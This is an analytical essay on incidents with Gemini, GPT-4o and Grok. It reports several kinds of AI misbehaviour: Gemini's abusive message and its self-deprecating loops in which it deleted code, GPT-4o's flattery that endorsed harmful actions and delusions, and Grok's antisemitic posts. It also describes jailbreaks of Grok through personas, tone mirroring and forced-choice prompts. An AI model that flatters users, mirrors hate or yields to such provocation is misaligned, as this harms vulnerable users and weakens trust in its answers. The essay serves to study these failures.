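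The abusive content presumably came from pretraining, and people have suggested several ways the conversation could have prompted it. In the forum thread *Why is Gemini telling the user to die*, one person guessed that a long series of repetitive questions resembled a science-fiction plot in which an AI finally snaps. Another thought Gemini was giving an example of verbal abuse. Niusha Shafiabady, a researcher at the Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that Gemini had produced content based on the theme of the conversation, "which was negative".

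The transcript gives some support to each of these theories. Phrases like "not needed" and "burden" are what an abusive carer might say to an old person, but neither of the last two questions was about abuse, and a carer would not call anyone "human". The science-fiction theory explains that word better. A long passage that the student had pasted in earlier also supports it slightly, because part of the passage reads like a chatbot talking about itself, with lines such as "I cannot personally feel emotions". If the theme mattered, replacing the questions about elder abuse with questions about geology, while keeping the stray text, should make hostile replies rarer.

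These causes can work together. The stray text could make an odd opening more likely, the model could have learned the hostile continuation in pretraining, and random sampling could then select it.

A hidden instruction from the user is an alternative to all of these explanations. MSPowerUser's *Shocking Google Gemini response tells user to die* mentions speculation that someone used a Gem, a customised version of Gemini, or a Google Docs file to insert a malicious prompt. In that case, reruns without the hidden material would look normal, and the obvious place to look for it would be Google's records. The public transcript can't rule this out, because it might not show everything the model received. But a prankster would have had to work through 19 exchanges about gerontology first, and no one has produced evidence of such a prompt, so this seems the least likely explanation.

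*Regarding viral post where gemini tells user to "please die"*, a post on Google's developer forum, claims that Gemini recognised from the stray text that the student was cheating on a test and responded appropriately. But Gemini had answered several earlier messages that also contained question numbers. The numbers also don't show whether the course allowed students to use a chatbot.

### Attempts to reproduce it

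The decisive test would be to send the same 20 messages to the same version of Gemini thousands of times, with and without the stray text. Google was in the best position to run this test but has not mentioned doing so in its public statements.

The nearest thing to a reproduction is a set of X posts collected in PPC Land's *Google's Gemini AI model generates harmful messages urging user self-harm*. Users had opened the shared conversation and continued it. When someone answered "But I don't want to", Gemini drafted a reply saying it would be "best for everyone" if the user died. Another draft included "Just do it", although Gemini also produced a message with crisis resources. Because the model was continuing text that already contained the abuse, these replies fit the sampling explanation well but are little evidence of why the abuse began.

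Another X user reported that the hostile replies occurred "pretty often if you have 1 trailing space". If he meant replies to the original quiz questions, they would be too frequent to explain as one-in-17-million bad luck. An extra space can affect a language model's output because it may change the tokens the model receives. In *Trailing space deterministic, comfirmed A/B test*, a developer reports that a trailing space changed which objects a later Gemini model found in a photo.

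But it isn't clear which message the X user was resending. He also said that waiting a little or switching accounts made the problem go away, which a trailing space alone would not explain. PPC Land says multiple users independently verified the incident, but that overstates the evidence. A few social media posts without counts are a reason to suspect a trigger, but not enough to establish one.

### Was the reply nonsensical?

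Google may have called the reply nonsensical only because it had nothing to do with whether social networks expand with age. But the word also suggests that the model had malfunctioned and that its output carried no information about the model itself.

Gemma can produce text that fits this description. In experiments by Soligo and colleagues, one Gemma model wrote "I AM FORGET NEVER. what am trying do doing!" after a user repeatedly rejected its answers. By contrast, the message Reddy received was grammatical, addressed him throughout, and built up from insults to a request that he die. Random sampling can't create that kind of order, so the model must have already learned it, and post-training must have left the model able to produce it in response to a homework question.

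So chance, like Tencent's "low-probability error", may explain why one user received the message and others didn't, but it doesn't explain why the model could write it to a student at all. The message's fluency isn't evidence that Gemini had the student's death as a goal, since a model can write a fluent threat the same way it writes a villain's lines in a story. A single report also can't show how often this happens, which a later section discusses.

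### Gemini's self-abusing loops in 2025

In 2025 Gemini became known for insulting itself. A screenshot from June shows it calling itself a fool that "can no longer be trusted", and it then deleted the code files it had created, according to Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug*. When another user asked for help with a coding problem, Gemini said it was going to have a stroke and then a "complete and total mental breakdown", and finally repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times, according to PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's cautiously optimistic*. Android Authority reports that Gemini called itself useless and an idiot when a third user wanted to merge some old files.

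Logan Kilpatrick, a Google product manager, replied on 7 August that this was "an annoying infinite looping bug" and that Gemini was "not having that bad of a day". A Google DeepMind spokesperson said the bug affected less than 1% of Gemini traffic, according to Windows Central. That is only an upper limit, but Gemini is so popular that the bug could still have affected many people.

A loop describes the 86 repetitions well. Each "I am a disgrace" makes the next one more likely, until the model has little chance of writing anything else. But a model could just as easily get stuck repeating "file not found", so the loop doesn't explain the self-hatred.

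Soligo and colleagues studied the self-hatred separately. They gave nine models tasks such as impossible number puzzles and rejected the answers over several turns, collecting 4,000 responses per model. Only Google's Gemma and Gemini models showed strong distress. More than 70% of one large Gemma model's eight-turn conversations contained highly negative emotion, compared with less than 1% for every non-Google model. Gemini 2.5 Flash went into spirals of self-criticism, apologising at one point for its "frankly astounding inability to solve this puzzle", but unlike Gemma it did not become incoherent.

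The researchers traced the tendency in Gemma to post-training. They cut distressed replies off after 20 tokens, before any emotion had appeared, and had models continue them. The continuations were highly distressed in 6% of cases for the post-trained Gemma, 2% for its base model, and none for the post-trained versions of Qwen and OLMo, which are competing models. The comparison included only models with public base versions, so it doesn't establish the cause in Gemini.

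This behaviour is a bug in the sense that Google should fix it, but it isn't a random glitch, because repeated failure triggered it reliably enough for outsiders to measure. It matches chatbot B from the first section, which has a disposition that certain conditions trigger. Soligo and colleagues could reproduce the distress at will, which also let them test a remedy. They trained Gemma to prefer calm replies over distressed ones, using just 280 pairs of examples, and the share of highly distressed responses in their tests fell from 35% to 0.3%.

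## The GPT-4o sycophancy update and its withdrawal, April 2025

Gemini is known to have told only one student to die. The sycophancy in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, affected many more people. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's short post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company published a fuller explanation a few days later.

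OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times, report that chief executive Sam Altman announced improvements to the model's "intelligence and personality" and that users complained right away about absurd flattery. OpenAI patched the system prompt late on Sunday, and on Monday 28 April it began rolling the model back to an earlier version, which took a day.

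*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) quotes one of the sillier replies, in which ChatGPT called a user's plan to sell literal "shit on a stick" genius and "performance art disguised as a gag gift". The user said ChatGPT also recommended investing $30,000.

Other responses could have hurt someone. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Another user reported that after an hour of conversation the model insisted they were a messenger from God. OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the updated model had fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

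Some of these users were probably testing the model. But describing a made-up symptom isn't a jailbreak, and someone who really had stopped taking their medication might send the same message.

### How user approval can train flattery

OpenAI had made several changes to the model's training to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, including a new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

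An invented example shows how changes that look good separately can do harm together. Suppose that training scores each reply by

R = (1 − w) × p + w × u

where p is the score from the primary signal, u is how much users like the reply, and w is the weight on users' approval. A user asks about a bad business plan. Honest criticism gets p = 0.8 and u = 0.6, while flattery gets p = 0.6 and u = 0.9. Honesty scores higher as long as w is below 0.4.

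Suppose that w starts at 0.1 and engineers try two changes, each of which adds 0.2. With either change alone, w is 0.3 and honesty still scores higher than flattery, 0.74 to 0.69. With both, w is 0.5 and flattery scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70. Over many rounds of reinforcement learning, even this small lead can produce a large change in behaviour.

The example depends on users liking flattery more than honesty, and there is good evidence that they often do. In a 2025 preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues had people read or hold conversations about personal conflicts. Participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than answers that didn't take their side. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that preference datasets, which record people's choices between answers and which developers use in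 post-training, also reward sycophancy.

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". The obvious check would be to retrain the update several times, leaving out one change each time, but OpenAI did not report doing this in either post. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a more definite account, in which teams at the company examined what went into the update and found that they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked.

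The system prompt may also have contributed. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". Willison suspects a line that told the model to try to match the user's vibe, but acknowledges that OpenAI never confirmed that removing it was part of the fix. If the prompt caused much of the flattery, less of it came from the reward signal.

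There is also evidence that most sycophancy does not come from human approval. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training, the stage that uses preferences between answers. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On the personal advice benchmark, OLMo 3 scored 53% as a base model, 84% after supervised fine-tuning and 88% after preference training.

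This doesn't refute OpenAI's account. Yang and colleagues studied small models trained on fixed preference datasets, without a live stream of thumbs-up data. They also asked where a model's overall level of sycophancy comes from, whereas OpenAI was explaining why one version of GPT-4o was worse than the one before. Earlier training could easily have made GPT-4o fairly sycophantic, and the new signal could have made it much more so. In that case, removing the signal would only bring back the fairly sycophantic model.

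### Why the checks did not stop the release

OpenAI tested the update in several ways, and the reasons why each test failed to stop it are quite different.

The offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, but not sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not part of the release process. These omissions are hard to excuse, because OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already included a rule against sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

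The safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly tested for direct harm by a malicious user, such as someone seeking help with a crime. The person with the bad business plan isn't malicious, and praising the plan doesn't violate a rule against dangerous information. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. Those tests could catch a bad answer to an explicit medical question, but they would be less likely to catch a model that congratulates someone who mentions in passing that they have stopped their medication.

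In the A/B tests, OpenAI gave candidate versions to a small number of users and compared how users rated the answers, which answers they preferred and how much they used ChatGPT. One version, known internally as HH, did best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day, according to four employees who spoke to the Times.

These tests were poorly suited to catching this fault because they measured nearly the same thing as the new reward signal. If training teaches a model to get more thumbs-up ratings by flattering users, a test that counts those ratings will show an improvement. Testing on more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

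In informal sessions that OpenAI calls "vibe checks", some expert testers found the model slightly off, but managers trusted the good results from real users instead.

Accounts differ on how vague the warning was. OpenAI said that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had found that HH validated users too readily and in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts might be compatible if people discussed the problem on Slack but didn't record it as a test result. If the employees are right, though, OpenAI had a fairly specific warning and its public account understated it.

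### A failure that the averages missed

The release of a bad update was rare, but the behaviour was widespread while the update was live. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch, and this was the only one it withdrew in this way. Users could ask about a soggy cereal cafe and be told that the idea had potential, without the conversation of 15 questions that preceded Bing's failures or the stray piece of text that perhaps triggered Gemini's.

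Such a common fault is easy to find if someone looks. If a model gives blatantly flattering answers to a share q of ordinary requests, the chance of seeing none in n sampled replies is (1 − q)ⁿ. If q were 10% (an invented figure, since OpenAI has not published the real one), a sample of 50 replies would contain no such answers only about 0.5% of the time. By contrast, almost any test a company could afford would miss a failure that occurs once in 17 million replies, as in the invented Gemini example.

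The update was worse on average than the model it replaced, unlike the usual case of a chatbot that does well on average and badly in a few strange conversations. OpenAI had measured users' average approval rather than the average harm to them, and treated approval as a sign that the model was good for them. Approval works well enough for detecting most faults, because people dislike wrong answers and insults, but flattery can increase both approval and harm.

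The effects on individual users still varied widely. Praise for a silly business idea is harmless if the user is joking, but the same tendency to agree can be disastrous for someone who believes they have a divine mission (a later section covers users with delusions or suicidal thoughts). A typical conversation could therefore reveal the tendency without showing how much harm it could do.

### Sycophancy after the rollback

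Sycophancy persisted in models from OpenAI and other developers after OpenAI restored the older model. Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo told Fortune (2025) that fully solving the problem would require substantial changes to how developers build and train models.

The best-known measurements come from Cheng, Lee and colleagues, whose preprint was published in its final form in *Science* in March 2026. They gave 11 models thousands of questions and descriptions of personal situations and counted how often each model explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than humans. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all from cases where the community had decided that the poster had. The models took the poster's side in 51% of these cases. They also endorsed 47% of statements about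 harmful actions, including forging a signature.

The 51% depends on treating Reddit's verdict as correct, and a model might have good reasons to disagree with a crowd of strangers. The *ELEPHANT* benchmark gets around this by presenting each conflict twice, once from each person's side. Cheng and colleagues had the models answer only whether the person telling the story was in the wrong, and calculated

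S = (number of conflicts in which the model clears both sides) / (total number of conflicts)

A model with firm but unusual moral views would blame the same person both times and score zero. The 11 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, averaged 48%, while answering at random would give 25%. GPT-4o wrote the versions told by the person at fault and may have made some of them too sympathetic, which would inflate the score. Even so, a result that far above chance is hard to explain without some tendency to side with whoever is asking.

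The benchmark also counts vague advice as sycophancy. Models avoided direct guidance in 84% of answers to general requests for advice, compared with 21% for humans. Such vagueness may be a fault, but it isn't necessarily flattery, since an assistant may hedge because it knows only part of the situation.

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to test whether sycophancy affects users. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. Some used a model that endorsed users about as often as commercial models do, and others used one that did not. Those with the sycophantic model felt about 25% more in the right afterwards and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted their model more and were keener to use it again. The researchers measured intentions straight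 after one conversation, so it isn't known how many participants later failed to apologise.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They had 1,500 people make choices in 30 kinds of task, such as investing, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, and was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Yet talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no chatbot. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had predicted the opposite.

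When the experimenters told the chatbot to be even more sycophantic, the effect shrank, and choices were about as far apart as they were without a chatbot. So sycophancy pushed people towards their first inclination, but the useful information in the answers normally had a stronger effect in the opposite direction.

The two sets of experiments disagree less than they seem to. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that was willing to disagree, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic chatbot with no chatbot. Both findings can be true, because sycophantic advice can be worse than frank advice but better than no advice. The tasks also matter, because most people have less pride at stake in an investment exercise than in a family quarrel.

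The findings on what users want also differed. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Together with the *Science* results, this suggests that people prefer the amount of agreement current chatbots provide to none, but don't want much more. That would explain why many people found the April update annoying, though not why HH won its A/B test. Perhaps the users in the test enjoyed the praise at first, or those who complained online were not typical.

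There is less evidence on whether newer models are improving. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend over time. OpenAI, however, reported an improvement in its own products in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). To train GPT-5, released in August 2025, the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

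The figures from real traffic are more convincing, because a model can learn to do well on a test that resembles its training. But these figures were preliminary, and OpenAI gave only the relative fall in sycophancy, so readers can't tell how common it was before or after. The company also decided what counted as sycophantic, so a model could score much better by no longer praising users excessively and still take their side in every family argument.

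### How well the correction worked

OpenAI's response was encouraging. It realised within days that the update was bad, withdrew it without waiting for a regulator or a court, and explained its mistakes in unusual detail. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to block future releases over behavioural problems, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. It later trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic.

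But the four-day response removed only the most blatantly sycophantic version. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to a version from late March called GG, which was also sycophantic. The company did not want to go back further because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding. Altman had written that the last couple of updates made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports however that OpenAI restored a version from November 2024. OpenAI described the restored version as the previous one, which fits Hill and Valentino-DeVries's account better.

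If the Times is right, OpenAI corrected the difference in sycophancy between HH and GG within days but left the remaining sycophancy in place for months. The company had also received a warning in March, when Altman and other leaders got many emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so it had no good way of knowing how many users were affected.

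Users noticed the April update's sycophancy because its praise was ridiculous enough to post as a joke. They are much less likely to notice when a model agrees with them tactfully, because each user sees only their own conversations and may conclude that they were right. Georgetown Law raised this concern about subtler sycophancy in July 2025, and also noted that OpenAI had not published the technical details of its fixes or had them independently checked. The rollback is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI can correct a change that users enjoy, although it is good evidence that the company can quickly reverse one they dislike.

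GPT-4o's later history shows how hard the second task is. OpenAI removed the model when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, but brought it back for paying subscribers after protests, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

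OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, although developers could still use it in their own products. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. If that figure covers all ChatGPT users, it amounts to hundreds of thousands of people, and it understates the model's appeal because people on free accounts couldn't choose it. OpenAI also said that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Those people liked the old model most, so their feedback probably has much the same bias as the thumbs-up ratings.

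## Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025

When Grok caused scandals in May and July 2025, its developer, xAI, blamed instructions in the model's prompt, whereas OpenAI had blamed training for its flattering update. Unlike the other chatbots, Grok writes much of its output in public. Anyone on X, the social network that Elon Musk owns along with xAI, can tag @grok under a post and get a reply in the same thread.

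### "White genocide" in answers about baseball

In May 2025 Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to questions about baseball, animals and taxes. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes its reply to a user who wanted to check a claim about a pitcher's pay. The reply called the genocide claim "highly debated" and added that South African courts had described it as "imagined", but didn't mention baseball.

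xAI announced on 15 May that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to stop employees from changing them without review. Something similar had happened in February, when users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer said that an employee had added it, thinking it would help.

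Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* concluded that, whatever values models absorb from their training data, "ultimately they express what their creators tell them to". That fits the South Africa replies, since someone had apparently told Grok what to say about a topic and Grok said it even where the topic was irrelevant. It fits less well with another post that month, in which Grok expressed doubt that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews. xAI linked that post to the same modification, according to the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), but an instruction about South Africa would not explain it. The July posts are even harder to explain this way, because the instructions that xAI blamed for them don't mention Jews or Hitler.

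### Sixteen hours in July

On Friday 4 July, Musk wrote that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Over the weekend, the company added instructions to Grok's published system prompt. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), the instructions were to assume that media viewpoints were biased, and not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if Grok could substantiate them.

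On Tuesday 8 July a user asked Grok to identify a woman in a screenshot. Grok said she was Cindy Steinberg, the name on a troll account that had called the children who died in floods at a Texas summer camp "future fascists". Grok accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children and added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say", an antisemitic meme. Grok had probably misidentified the woman. NPR found a 2021 TikTok video that appears to be the one in the screenshot, and the X account Grok tagged seems to have no connection with her.

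When several users asked what the remark about the surname meant, Grok called it a reference to a "pattern-noticing meme" and said that people with names like Steinberg "keep popping up in extreme leftist activism", CBS News reported. Far-right users were delighted. Under a post by Andrew Torba, who founded the social network Gab, someone asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to "deal with this problem", meaning Jews. Grok answered, "Adolf Hitler, no question." When a user asked why Hitler would be effective, it wrote approvingly about camps. It also adopted the name "MechaHitler", after a robotic Hitler in the video game Wolfenstein 3D.

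Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces xAI's timeline. The faulty update went live at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July and stayed active for 16 hours, until about 3 PM the next day. xAI says it noticed the bad replies that morning and began investigating immediately, so Grok kept posting for at least three hours after the company knew. Grok then answered only with images for a while before stopping altogether.

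### How far users provoked the posts

On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". He later blamed a "system prompt regression" that let people manipulate Grok, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler*.

He was right about some of the posts. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust, and other users asked for violent rape stories, so those replies aren't unprompted failures. The question about a historical figure was also heavily loaded, and whoever asked it under Torba's post probably hoped for the answer they got. The "MechaHitler" reply may have come from a forced choice. In *No, Grok, No*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses an exchange in which the other option seems to have been "Gigajew", and says no other language model would have fallen for the trick.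 He also warns that messages to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot may not show all of the provocation.

But the remark about the surname came in answer to a request to identify someone. The user hadn't asked about Jews. The Forward similarly describes Grok answering "banal questions" with attacks on people who had Jewish surnames. Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University, thought Musk's point had some validity but did not "fully explain" the pro-Nazi posts, as he told Engadget in *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*

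A tenant who asks a chatbot for help with a letter has a private conversation, so any provocation must come from him or from the chatbot's own replies. On X, Grok also reads what other people have posted in the thread, so a user with an innocent question can get an answer provoked by a troll's earlier post. The person who received the surname reply did not provoke it, but the material around it was nasty. On a scale from neutral prompts to deliberate attacks, I would place that reply a little above neutral and the praise of Hitler much closer to deliberate attack.

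Even the replies that users provoked reflect somewhat poorly on Grok, because being too compliant is a fault in a chatbot. Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor, told the Washington Post in *X ordered its Grok chatbot to 'tell like it is.'* (2025) that the bigger question was whether prodding by many users had caused the rants or the standing instructions had been flawed all along. xAI investigated and blamed the instructions.

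### The three lines

xAI published its findings late on Friday 11 July. An update to an "upstream code path", software that helps to prepare what the model receives, had accidentally brought back some deprecated instructions, meaning ones that the company had meant to retire. To find the harmful ones, xAI ran ablations, which involve removing part of a prompt and testing whether the behaviour changes. It identified three passages, which Engadget quotes in full:

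- Grok speaks bluntly and does not mind offending "politically correct" people.
- It should work out a post's tone, context and language, and match them in its answer.
- It should write as a person would and "keep it engaging", without repeating information from the original post.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its "core values" in order to be engaging, and to match earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused. This is plausible because each hateful reply adds to the hate speech in the thread that Grok's next reply could match.

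There is also outside evidence that Grok copies people's tone. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik et al., 2026) collected 182,707 public threads involving Grok from March to early October 2025, about 1.1 million posts in total. It found that Grok generally withstood direct abuse, but that users could get past its safeguards without a complicated jailbreak by having it adopt a persona or mirror a tone. The faulty update was active for only 16 hours of those seven months, so mirroring was probably a lasting tendency that the retired line made worse.

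Grok made an antisemitic claim about Hollywood before the update, which is a problem for xAI's account. MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* describes a thread from the preceding weekend, in which a user asked Grok what a viral post meant by saying that films become almost impossible to enjoy "once you know". Grok listed "anti-white stereotypes" and "forced diversity". When another user asked whether a particular group was responsible, Grok said that Jewish executives dominated the major studios. In an earlier answer on the subject, it had criticised "antisemitic myths" about Jewish control of Hollywood. Either the prompt, which xAI edited that weekend, or the model had therefore changed before 11 PM on 7 July.

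The three lines also never appeared in the prompts that xAI had been publishing since May. Outsiders looking for the cause found and blamed the "politically incorrect" line from the weekend, which xAI deleted on the Tuesday. Publishing a prompt is not much use if the model also receives instructions from elsewhere.

Outsiders can detect a hidden change without seeing the prompt, though. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, put the same questions to a model twice, convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure the similarity s between the two batches' averages. They then shuffle the answers between the batches many times and calculate

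p = (number of shuffles with similarity of s or less) / (total number of shuffles)

A small p means that chance rarely produces batches this different, so the prompt has probably changed. In an experiment with Grok 4, the method was correct on all 50 comparisons, 37 with a changed prompt and 13 without. The researchers made these changes themselves, and a real audit would have to repeat the test over months without raising false alarms. The test would show only that Grok's answers had changed, and someone would still have to read them to identify the change, such as new praise for Hitler.

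### Was the cause "independent of the underlying language model"?

xAI insisted that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". In one sense this may be true. The company describes no change to the model itself on the night of 7 July, and Mowshowitz notes that, by all reports, the private version of Grok in a separate tab behaved normally while the public account was praising Hitler. If both ran on the same model, the difference must have come from what surrounded it.

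But xAI's experiments don't establish independence, because as far as its statement shows they varied only the prompt. Let h(m, s) be the share of replies that are antisemitic when model m receives instructions s in a fixed set of threads. The ablations compared

h(Grok, with the lines) and h(Grok, without the lines)

xAI published no figures, but suppose the first was 5% and the second 0.01%. The lines would then have made Grok far worse. To learn whether the model mattered, xAI would also have to measure h(another model, with the lines). If that were also 5%, the lines would be dangerous in almost any chatbot and xAI's claim would be roughly right. If it were 0.01%, the failure would have required both the lines and something particular to Grok.

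I think the second result is more likely. A chatbot that is unafraid to offend could be rude about someone's taste in music or call a popular policy stupid. The three lines don't mention surnames. Grok added the meme about them, an explanation of it and a favourable view of Hitler as a problem-solver, although the threads must have contributed. Post-training is supposed to stop a model from writing such things, even under a carelessly worded prompt.

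Messing made a related argument before xAI had published the three lines. He thought a change in training was a more likely explanation than the "politically incorrect" line, and said that if only one system prompt kept Grok from Nazi rhetoric, it was like "attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". Futurism cites a report in The Information that partly supports his view. In it, a person who had worked closely with Grok models said that the underlying model probably had no Nazi tendencies, but that the new version on X seemed to lack some basic controls that developers usually add after pretraining.

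Musk contradicted xAI's claim that the underlying model had nothing to do with the posts almost as soon as xAI made it. On 12 July he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* (2025). He expected the next foundation model to be much better. He may have been talking about Grok's politics in general as well as its antisemitism, but looking to a better model for the remedy suggests that he thought the current one was part of the problem.

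Nobody appears to have published a test of the three lines on other models. Mowshowitz was "very confident" that adding the "politically incorrect" line, which is not one of the three, to the system prompts of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything like this, but he was predicting from experience. His best guess was that xAI had fine-tuned the model, perhaps with some emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broader bad behaviour.

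Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt 'White Nationalist Tone' During Experiment* describes the closest thing to a comparison with other chatbots. CNN correspondent Hadas Gold asked Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok 4 whether people should be careful around Jews, and all three gave straightforward, non-hateful answers. She then told them to answer in "an edgy, white nationalist tone". Gemini and ChatGPT refused, while Grok produced a rant about Jews controlling the banks and television. CNN repeated the test over several days, and by the Sunday Grok had stopped responding that way.

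This suggests that Grok was unusually likely to adopt a hateful tone when asked. It doesn't answer the question about the three lines, because Gold openly asked for hatred and Grok 4 was a newer model than the one that ran on X on 8 July. She was also comparing finished products, each with its own system prompt and filters.

Researchers could easily test the effect of the three lines properly by showing several models the same X threads, with and without the lines in their system prompts, and sampling a few hundred replies each way. If Claude and ChatGPT also began remarking on Jewish surnames when given the lines, every company that tells its chatbot to be engaging and match the user's tone would need to worry. If only Grok did, xAI would need to examine how it trained Grok.

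### How Grok 4 got the surname Hitler

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the shutdown. Users soon found that if they asked for its surname, with no other text, it consistently replied "Hitler", as *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports.

According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), Grok 4 has no surname, so it searched the internet for one and found the viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Press coverage of the first failure had become source material for another. Outsiders speculated that something similar happened with Bing Chat once the web was full of articles about Sydney, but in Grok's case xAI confirmed it.

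This is a clearer example of an unprompted failure than almost anything Grok posted on 8 July, because the question was neutral and wasn't part of a thread of angry strangers. Grok 4 also answered consistently, so it resembles chatbot B, which fails every time its trigger appears. But the model treated what people had written about Grok as information about its own identity, and it would presumably have given a different name if the meme had used one. The answer therefore isn't evidence that Grok 4 admired Hitler.

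Similarly, when users asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", it reasoned that an AI has no opinion of its own, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. The prompt contained no instruction to do this.

xAI responded by editing the prompts again. One new instruction said that "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted" on questions about Grok's identity, behaviour or preferences. Another told it to form its own view, whatever Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok had said. For the habit of consulting Musk's opinions, xAI added that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). So within days of saying that the model was not to blame for one embarrassment, the company was planning to change the model because of another.

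Telling Grok not to search for itself stops the feedback only while it is answering questions. Developers also train new models on text from the web, which now contains many articles about MechaHitler. No one knows whether these articles will affect how later versions of Grok describe themselves.

### The model and the operator

Often one company trains a model and another writes the system prompt, so it matters a lot whether the training or the prompt caused a failure. xAI did both for Grok and is responsible either way, but the cause still matters for deciding what to fix.

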